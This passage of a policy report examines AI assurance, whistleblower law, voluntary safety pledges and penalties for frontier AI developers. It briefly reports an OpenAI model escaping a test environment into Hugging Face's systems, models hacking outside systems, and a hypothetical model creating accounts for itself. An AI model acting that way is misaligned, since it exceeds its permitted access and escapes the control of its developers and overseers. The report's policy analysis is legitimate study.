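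Governments have sometimes covered risks that private insurers would not. When insurers would insure only part of the possible damage from a nuclear accident, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the nuclear industry's liability and promised public money for damage beyond the private insurance. A similar scheme for AI would keep insurers in the market, but taxpayers would bear the part of the risk that most needs an audit.

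### Respectability without scrutiny

Critics suspect that companies often buy assurance for its marketing value, and some companies' announcements support them. In October 2026 the Malaysian technology group Aventra announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in a press release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026). The release claims that corporate customers can now "entirely bypass" their own months-long reviews of the company's products. A bank that skipped its review would know less about the software than if it had done one, because the certificate doesn't cover what the bank's reviewers would have tested.

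Certification marks also influence people who never check what they certify. Participants in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. DSIT concludes that such shortcuts can be an effective way to build trust, though they can do this even when the trust is undeserved.

Website privacy seals, an older kind of digital certificate, show what can go wrong. A 2011 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman examined websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The requirements were lax, and the sites with the most to gain from looking honest were the most likely to apply. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with failing, in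 more than 1,000 cases, to carry out the yearly checks it had promised, and the company settled.

TRUSTe's history shows that a voluntary certificate can attract the wrong companies if it is easy to get. It doesn't prove that certifiers of AI management are lax, and accredited certifiers face a supervisor that TRUSTe did not have.

Defenders reply that every profession starts with uneven quality and improves as it acquires standards and its members become liable for bad work. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' body, welcomes the British roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which match the principles of its own code. Accountants are a fair precedent, but they improved partly because investors and regulators could pursue them after a company collapsed.

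Standards for AI assurance are developing faster than legal liability for the firms that provide it. For example, a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a bank's chatbot would usually have no contract with the firm that certified the chatbot and little chance of suing that firm. In the United States, the federal draft bill on licensed auditors would protect these auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophes. If legislators remove the threat of lawsuits, they will need another way to check whether certificates are reliable.

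As incident reports accumulate, a regulator could use Edelman's method to compare the rate of serious incidents at certified companies with the rate at similar uncertified companies. It would have to allow for the possibility that certified companies look harder for incidents and report more of them. If certified companies still did no better, banks and insurers would have good reason to stop counting the certificate in their favor.

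## Protecting employees who report risks

Certifiers and auditors mostly see what a developer shows them, while its employees may know what it left out. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut testing time from months to days. Testers said that an earlier six-month test had revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months. They also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released, which would not be clear from a list of test scores. The story is one of sixteen in *Anonymous Sources*, a collection from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns.

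An employee who speaks up may lose her job and the shares the company has promised her. If she is on a work visa, she may also lose the right to stay in the country. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce these risks.

### The gap in ordinary whistleblower law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, such as an accountant who reports that her employer is hiding losses from shareholders. A safety researcher who thinks a new model might escape its developer's control often can't point to a broken law, because no law forbids a company to build such a model.

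*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the American rules as a patchwork. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception. In summer 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency.

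LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a developer can neutralise a whistleblower statute with a broad nondisclosure agreement, unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising the company. By refusing, he risked losing shares he had already earned, worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, or about 85% of his family's net worth. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, and those who did could not even mention that it existed.

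Vox published the terms in May. OpenAI then said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. It dropped the clause from its standard agreement and released most former employees from it. Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known the agreements let the company take back shares. Vox later reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved those terms.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing bans on criticism, create anonymous ways to report risks, support open criticism and refrain from retaliating. According to AIWI, the affair influenced both SB 53 and the main federal bill. OpenAI backed away from its own agreement voluntarily, which left every other developer free to write a similar one.

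### Six questions about a disclosure

A person's legal protection depends on who she is, what she reports, how sure she must be, whom she tells, what retaliation the law bans, and what she can claim if her employer retaliates anyway. The table compares SB 53, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
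|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only for reports of lawbreaking | Anyone who learned the information through work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law in the areas it covers, including the AI Act from August 2026 | A security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
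| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Whom they can tell | Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Employer or public authority; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior or colleague who can act |
| What the employer may not do | Retaliate, or use contracts and policies to prevent a report | Cause any unjustified harm, including to reputation | Dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate |
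| What they can claim | Court order to stop retaliation; legal fees; other remedies under state law | Reinstatement and back pay; damages in some countries | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

None of the three requires the whistleblower to be right. A researcher who reasonably misreads a test result keeps her protection.

### California's two groups of employees

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a catastrophic danger even if the developer has broken no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the size of this group is uncertain. A court might include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or it might include only the few people on the safety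 team who work on catastrophic risks.

Suppose an engineer who maintains the billing system notices that a model has been creating accounts for itself. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, so it covers her if she thinks the developer failed to report an incident as SB 53 requires. If she thinks only that the model is dangerous, she may have no protection, even though a colleague on the safety team could be protected for reporting the same evidence.

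The danger must also be large enough to be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. LawAI calls the law's threshold of 50 casualties unprecedented in whistleblower law and worries that it will deter people from reporting, since nobody can reliably calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person.

Under SB 53, large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. According to the California Legislature's final text, the developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors quarterly, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. An employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her concern. If she reports an honest hunch and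 her manager works out who she is, she may have no claim under SB 53 even though she followed the company's procedure. Identifying her may be easy if, for example, she reported a concern about a test that only four people saw.

If an employee sues over her dismissal, for example, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak.

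The state itself can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. LawAI also points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so the state might protect an employee who gives a warning but be unable to act on it. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which should at least show whether anyone is making them.

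### The EU's broader protection and its reporting tool

The EU directive covers many more people. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for AI insiders, explain that it also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. This could matter in AI, where couples sometimes both work in the industry. The directive also protects reports about attempts to get round a law, as well as plain breaches.

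The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees who report breaches of EU law, but not those who warn of danger more generally. This restriction matters less than it would in America, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks a developer has ignored such a risk can therefore report this as a breach. Koivula and Koch are unsure whether the directive would cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. They also warn that some member states may be slow to add the AI Act to their national whistleblower laws.

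The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider submit documents anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive the reports and need a whistleblower's consent to pass on the person's identity. They promise to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, calls it the first in the world specifically for AI, but could not verify how well it works in practice. People without a professional connection can use a separate complaints form, though not anonymously, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI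 Act*.

The channel accepts reports from anywhere. An employee in San Francisco could use it to report to an office that can demand documents, test the model and fine the company. However, EU law would protect her job only if it also governed her employment.

### The federal bill's test of danger

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025. The bill would apply the "substantial and specific danger" test from the law on government employees to the AI industry. The test has no minimum number of deaths, so a researcher could report a model that might kill five people.

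Under the bill, a report about such a danger is protected only if it concerns a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, their July analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), that no federal whistleblower law has used this wording before. They argue that the whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded badly. The company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new filter, and claim that the whistleblower had no protection. Courts might take years to decide what "appropriately" means. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase.

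They also want the bill to mention shares explicitly. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court awarded double back pay but counted only salary, an engineer who spent a year out of work would receive about $557,000, equal to her full pay for that year. But if she also lost $2 million in unvested shares, the award would cover only about 22% of her total loss. A court might add damages for the shares, but the case law is unsettled, so she would have to decide whether to report a risk without knowing if she could recover them.

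The bill would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against someone who makes a protected report. But an employee who believes the agreement is valid may never make a report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, addresses this problem with Rule 21F-17. The rule makes it illegal to impede reports to the SEC, even if no one has been silenced. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. They want a similar rule for AI.

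In June 2026, two of the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House discussion draft, also protects whistleblowers, though Sayidali and colleagues think Grassley's original bill is stronger. That bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Some campaigners put other measures first. In September, Kokotajlo and others signed a coalition letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that asked the Senate for binding safety standards and independent evaluations and mentioned whistleblowers only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

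### A contractor and a missing result

Suppose a biologist in San Francisco tests an unreleased model as a freelance contractor. In her test, novices using the model get much further on a harmless stand-in for a weapons task than novices using only the internet. A month later, the developer publishes a model report in which it states that the model gives novices no material help and doesn't mention her test. The developer may have found a flaw in the test, but nobody has told her of one, and she thinks the report is misleading.

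SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so hers is the kind of complaint the law needs. An employee who reasonably believed the same thing could take it to the Attorney General with legal protection. But she is a contractor, and according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details when asked why these amendments were made. The Attorney General could still read her evidence, but the developer could end her contract in response without breaking SB 53. LawAI thinks a contractor who has worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she is really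 an employee.

The federal bill would cover her as an independent contractor, but it wouldn't protect her complaint that the model report was misleading. A misleading report breaks California law, and the bill protects reports of lawbreaking only when the law is federal. She would have to base her claim on the danger itself and show that the developer had failed to respond appropriately to it. If the developer had added a filter after seeing her result, it would have a defence, even though its public report still misled readers.

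A researcher who reports risks is less protected if she works for an outside evaluation organisation. Gitau and colleagues explain that these organisations often test models under an unpaid partnership, so their researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. On a plain reading, the federal bill would not protect them from the developer. The same gap could affect the assessors now embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI, whose right to criticise those companies comes mainly from negotiated terms. A developer can punish an evaluator simply by closing her account.

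The location of her work matters too. She would be better protected in New York, where the general law covers contractors and reports of danger. If EU law governed her contract, the directive would protect her, and she could disclose that the developer had failed to assess a systemic risk properly. She might also qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if the report misled shareholders, though AIWI advises anyone considering this to see a lawyer first.

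Something similar happened in finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported shareholder fraud. Two senators later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover from the start anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would protect the biologist in either job, but not an academic who finds a fault in a public chatbot.

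### What happened after insiders spoke

Most recent disclosures have been anonymous. AIWI's sixteen cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and it counts fewer named AI whistleblowers over nearly a decade. Some concern business matters, such as slow progress on data centres. These four are about safety:

| Disclosure | Who spoke | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had shortened its safety tests (April 2025) | Eight people, including a tester | METR confirmed that it had had little time; questions in Congress |
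| Meta's rules allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with children (August 2025) | An anonymous employee | Meta revised the rules; 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies; a Senate investigation |
| Users had asked xAI's Grok for child sexual abuse material, and it sometimes complied (September 2025) | More than 30 current and former workers | Investigations and regulatory action in several countries |
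| Managers at X and xAI had ignored repeated warnings about such material (February 2026) | More than six former employees | French police raided xAI's offices days later |

AIWI presents these events as consequences, but the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. Meta confirmed that the leaked document was real and changed it, so the leak very probably caused the change. Police rarely plan a raid in a few days, so the French investigation had probably begun before the last story appeared. AIWI also selected the cases, and people are more likely to remember a leak that had results.

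In most of the sixteen cases, insiders went to journalists, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to journalists. Several of the cases involved harm to children, which the public immediately understands. A worrying result from a weapons test would be harder to explain and more dangerous to publish.

Anonymity gives employees only limited protection. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news stories based on leaks, and it compared them with internal records to find which employees had seen the information.

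OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's burden-of-proof rule is meant for disputes like this, but her reported concerns fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

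Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote in a post that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. It reached far more people than a report to an Attorney General would, but a general warning like his gives a regulator little to investigate.

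### What finance shows about rewards

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

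Rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study but only 14% of those in other industries. The comparison isn't an experiment, and healthcare may differ in other ways, for instance because a nurse can easily recognise a false bill. The economists also found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

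In 2010, Congress created a reward scheme for whistleblowers who report securities violations. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Koivula and Koch credit the programme with more than $6.3 billion in sanctions, though the SEC would have found some of these frauds without help. In 2021, about a fifth of the awards went to people outside the United States, according to AIWI. However, the programme depends on an active regulator, and *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes less enforcement and smaller awards.

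The finding that insiders notice problems early should apply to AI, because even fewer outsiders can examine an unreleased model than can read a company's accounts. The SEC's reward scheme is harder to copy because it pays whistleblowers a share of the fine. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and on the SEC's terms a whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000 of that maximum, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Someone who reported a danger that broke no law would get nothing. The EU's AI Office offers no rewards, although the EU's fines could support much larger ones. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, and a 10% reward would be $60 million.

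Gitau and colleagues suggest another approach, letting a whistleblower's shares vest early. That would remove much of what she would lose by speaking, even when there is no fine to split. She would also own shares in the company she has accused, and her report might reduce their value.

### Secrets, false alarms and distrust

Developers worry that a whistleblower law would give employees an excuse to leak trade secrets. The American proposals limit this danger by protecting reports to officials and managers, not to the press. California exempts whistleblower reports from its public records law. The EU directive allows someone to reveal a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

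The worry is more serious for proposals that protect employees who go public. The EU directive already protects them if the authorities have not acted by a deadline, usually three months, or if the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the federal bill, with an exception for classified information. This exception is too narrow, because a method for getting past a biological-weapons safeguard may not be classified. Legislators could protect employees who reveal that a safeguard has failed without protecting those who publish instructions for defeating it.

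Employers also expect mistaken or self-interested complaints. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises companies, warns of claims based on safeguards that someone "deemed insufficient", or on other subjective concerns. The federal bill would not protect reports that an employee makes in bad faith or knows to be false, but honest mistakes would still take up officials' time. If one report in fifty is right and each takes two days to check, officials will spend 100 working days for each real warning. That time is worth spending if the office employs people who can recognise a real warning and the warning prevents a disaster. LawAI says California still has to build this expertise.

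AIWI and CARMA propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of her report, as they already do under California's general law. This would make opportunistic reports more attractive, because an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could report a minor concern first. The employer could overturn the presumption with evidence, so a company that has documented the poor work should still win.

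Protected reporting might also damage trust inside a company. If managers think any colleague may go to the Attorney General, they could show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer people able to spot mistakes. But LawAI points out that the law also gives a developer good reason to tell its staff when it has reported an incident, because otherwise they may report it themselves. Employees who trust an official channel also have less need to call a journalist.

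### What the companies promise

Several developers have policies that go further than the law in some respects. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, and the company has a 24-hour line for anonymous reports. AIWI's main criticisms are that the ban on retaliation may not be legally binding and that the policy doesn't clearly separate the people who handle reports from the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives.

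According to AIWI, OpenAI was still the only major developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy in January 2026. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. A group of whistleblower and AI organisations had been campaigning for companies to publish their policies (*Call on AI companies*), because employees and outside experts cannot spot weaknesses in a policy they haven't seen.

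The companies differ more on contracts. The Future of Life Institute grades developers on whether they have publicly stated that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop anyone from reporting a safety concern. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A company could score zero without having silenced anyone, because the grade covers only published statements. Anthropic's standard severance terms banned criticism of the company until mid-2024, when it began removing the clause and promised not to enforce it.

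The EU's Code of Practice puts some pressure on companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit not to retaliate against employees who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. xAI is a signatory, despite its score. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and publishing it on the company's website. Since publication is only an example, a signatory can keep its policy private.

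## Voluntary pledges and binding rules

A developer can change its whistleblowing policy, and most of its other safety promises, whenever it likes. The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord has already led to a deadline for hiring auditors, which no federal law has done, but a company that misses it will face no penalty.

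### The September accord

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg wrote the first draft after talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before.

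The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four things, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developer intends), and that stop it from entering computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
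- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Listed companies use a similar structure for their accounts, but their investors can read the accountant's opinion. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies had already taken some of the steps or promised to take them.

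The accord came without dates. On 3 December, the signatories met the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
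| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish its plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping the accord |

The deadline applies to hiring an auditor, and there is no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it nothing to examine until 2028 and still meet the deadline. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

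The hiring deadline may also require little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside assessors. It requires more of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. If each has a competent auditor with real access by the spring, the accord will have widened outside scrutiny faster than any statute has.

Trump and Johnson argued for keeping the accord voluntary. Trump said the companies have every reason to behave, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and he expects them to police one another (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Johnson said the technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord leaves room for later laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu (2026),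 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump's argument is strongest for harm that falls on the company itself, such as a security failure that drives away customers, and weaker for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after models had hacked outside systems.

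### How companies kept earlier pledges

Researchers have studied two earlier sets of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included letting outsiders attack their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly what their models could and could not do.

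Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) tested this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

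These scores measure visible compliance, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. Some signatories mainly built products on other companies' models, so parts of the pledge hardly applied to them. Even so, two years after the signatories made their promises in public, outsiders could confirm only about half of them.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. The twenty companies that eventually signed promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the level of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Using criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the summit, which left about eight signatories with no framework to grade.

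The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework gave a numerical limit on risk or stated which capabilities would make the company pause development, although the pledge had been about these limits. The criteria came from older industries with far more data on accidents, so a low score partly reflects the field's immaturity.

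A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to enforce a voluntary pledge. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental and maintained that it was honouring the commitments. No one had the authority to decide whether the commitments covered experimental releases.

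The best-known reversal came from Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026, it removed this unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that the promise made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that some of the policy's strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

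The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced the regular risk reports that METR now reviews, so outsiders have more evidence than before, although they no longer have the promise. Anthropic's best defence is that a company should openly withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep. But people valued the commitment because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep, and competitive pressure was the most predictable reason that would happen.

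### Why pledges fail, and what they do well

Suppose two developers are about to release models, and each could spend another month testing. A developer that waits alone loses $100 million in sales, but if both wait, neither loses customers to the other. Both might prefer that both wait, yet each will release early if it expects the other to. A pledge solves this problem only if each company believes the other will keep it, and Anthropic's reversal shows why that belief is easily lost.

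Companies that never sign further weaken the accord, which does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Signatories can also change what a promise means while claiming to keep it. Zhu's study found that developers clearly announced only about a third of the material changes to their safety frameworks.

Voluntary action still has strengths, including speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, and the companies agreed on deadlines about two months later. By contrast, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its duties do not begin until January 2027. Companies can also act on dangers that legislators did not foresee. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues report, although nothing in California's SB 53 would have required it to.

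The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was free to make either decision.

Pledges have also served as trials for later laws. Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks in 2023. Under the Seoul commitments, 20 companies then pledged to write one, and in 2025 the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 made such frameworks a legal duty or something close to it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing them, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. Legislators would have found it much harder to require a document that no company had ever written. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI may serve as a similar trial.

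### What a fine is worth

A law can bind companies that refuse to sign anything, and a developer cannot revise it alone. Whether it changes their conduct depends partly on the penalty. A company that cares only about money will obey when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the state detects and punishes a violation, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of just over $500 million a year, so it takes in $100,000 in less than two hours.

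If such a company skipped tests that its framework requires and released its model a week early, it wouldn't gain the full $9.6 million, because it would have sold its older products that week anyway. But even if it gained only a tenth of that, $960,000, the gain would be almost ten times the expected fine. To deter the company, the state would have to raise the maximum fine to $9.6 million or the chance of detection to 96%.

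The calculation shows why audits and whistleblower protection matter for enforcement. Both raise p, which can deter violations as much as a larger fine. The calculation also leaves out some costs of a violation. A court might count many violations in one episode, and a company that admits to breaking a safety law may lose customers or face lawsuits. The law also gives employees more leverage within the company. A safety manager who wants another week of testing can say that the law requires it, which is harder to overrule than an appeal to a voluntary policy.

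### Penalties and enforcers compared

| | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Private lawsuits under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Employees can sue over retaliation; no express ban on other suits |
| New York | Attorney General; a state office handles registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Expressly excluded |
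| Illinois | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Expressly excluded |
| EU | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None created by the AI Act; downstream firms can complain to the AI Office |

An earlier version of New York's bill set penalties ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to CCIA, a technology trade association that objected to them. The state can also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its registration or to correct false information in it (KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026)). In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the act (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

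The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it could reach about 11 days' revenue, while California's maximum for one violation would be about 26 minutes' revenue. If a violation had a 10% chance of being detected, the EU's largest fine would cost the developer 0.3% of annual revenue on average, or roughly one day's revenue. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably the greater threat, since losing the European market would cost far more than that.

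The New York and Illinois laws exclude private lawsuits, so enforcement depends on whether each state's Attorney General chooses to act. Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53 has no comparable ban, though only California's Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. Victims can also use older laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer fraud statute and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. If they win, the damages could deter careless testing more than SB 53's penalties do.

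### Where mandates fall short

Statutes are slow to change. SB 53 did not cover the first known hacks by OpenAI's model, and only California's Legislature can widen its definitions. Even the EU, which can change its computation threshold without a new law, had not committed to doing so by April 2026.

A mandate may also lead a company that must publish a framework, file a summary and pass a compliance audit to put its effort into documents that satisfy a lawyer. This reduces safety if the staff who write the documents would otherwise have been testing models.

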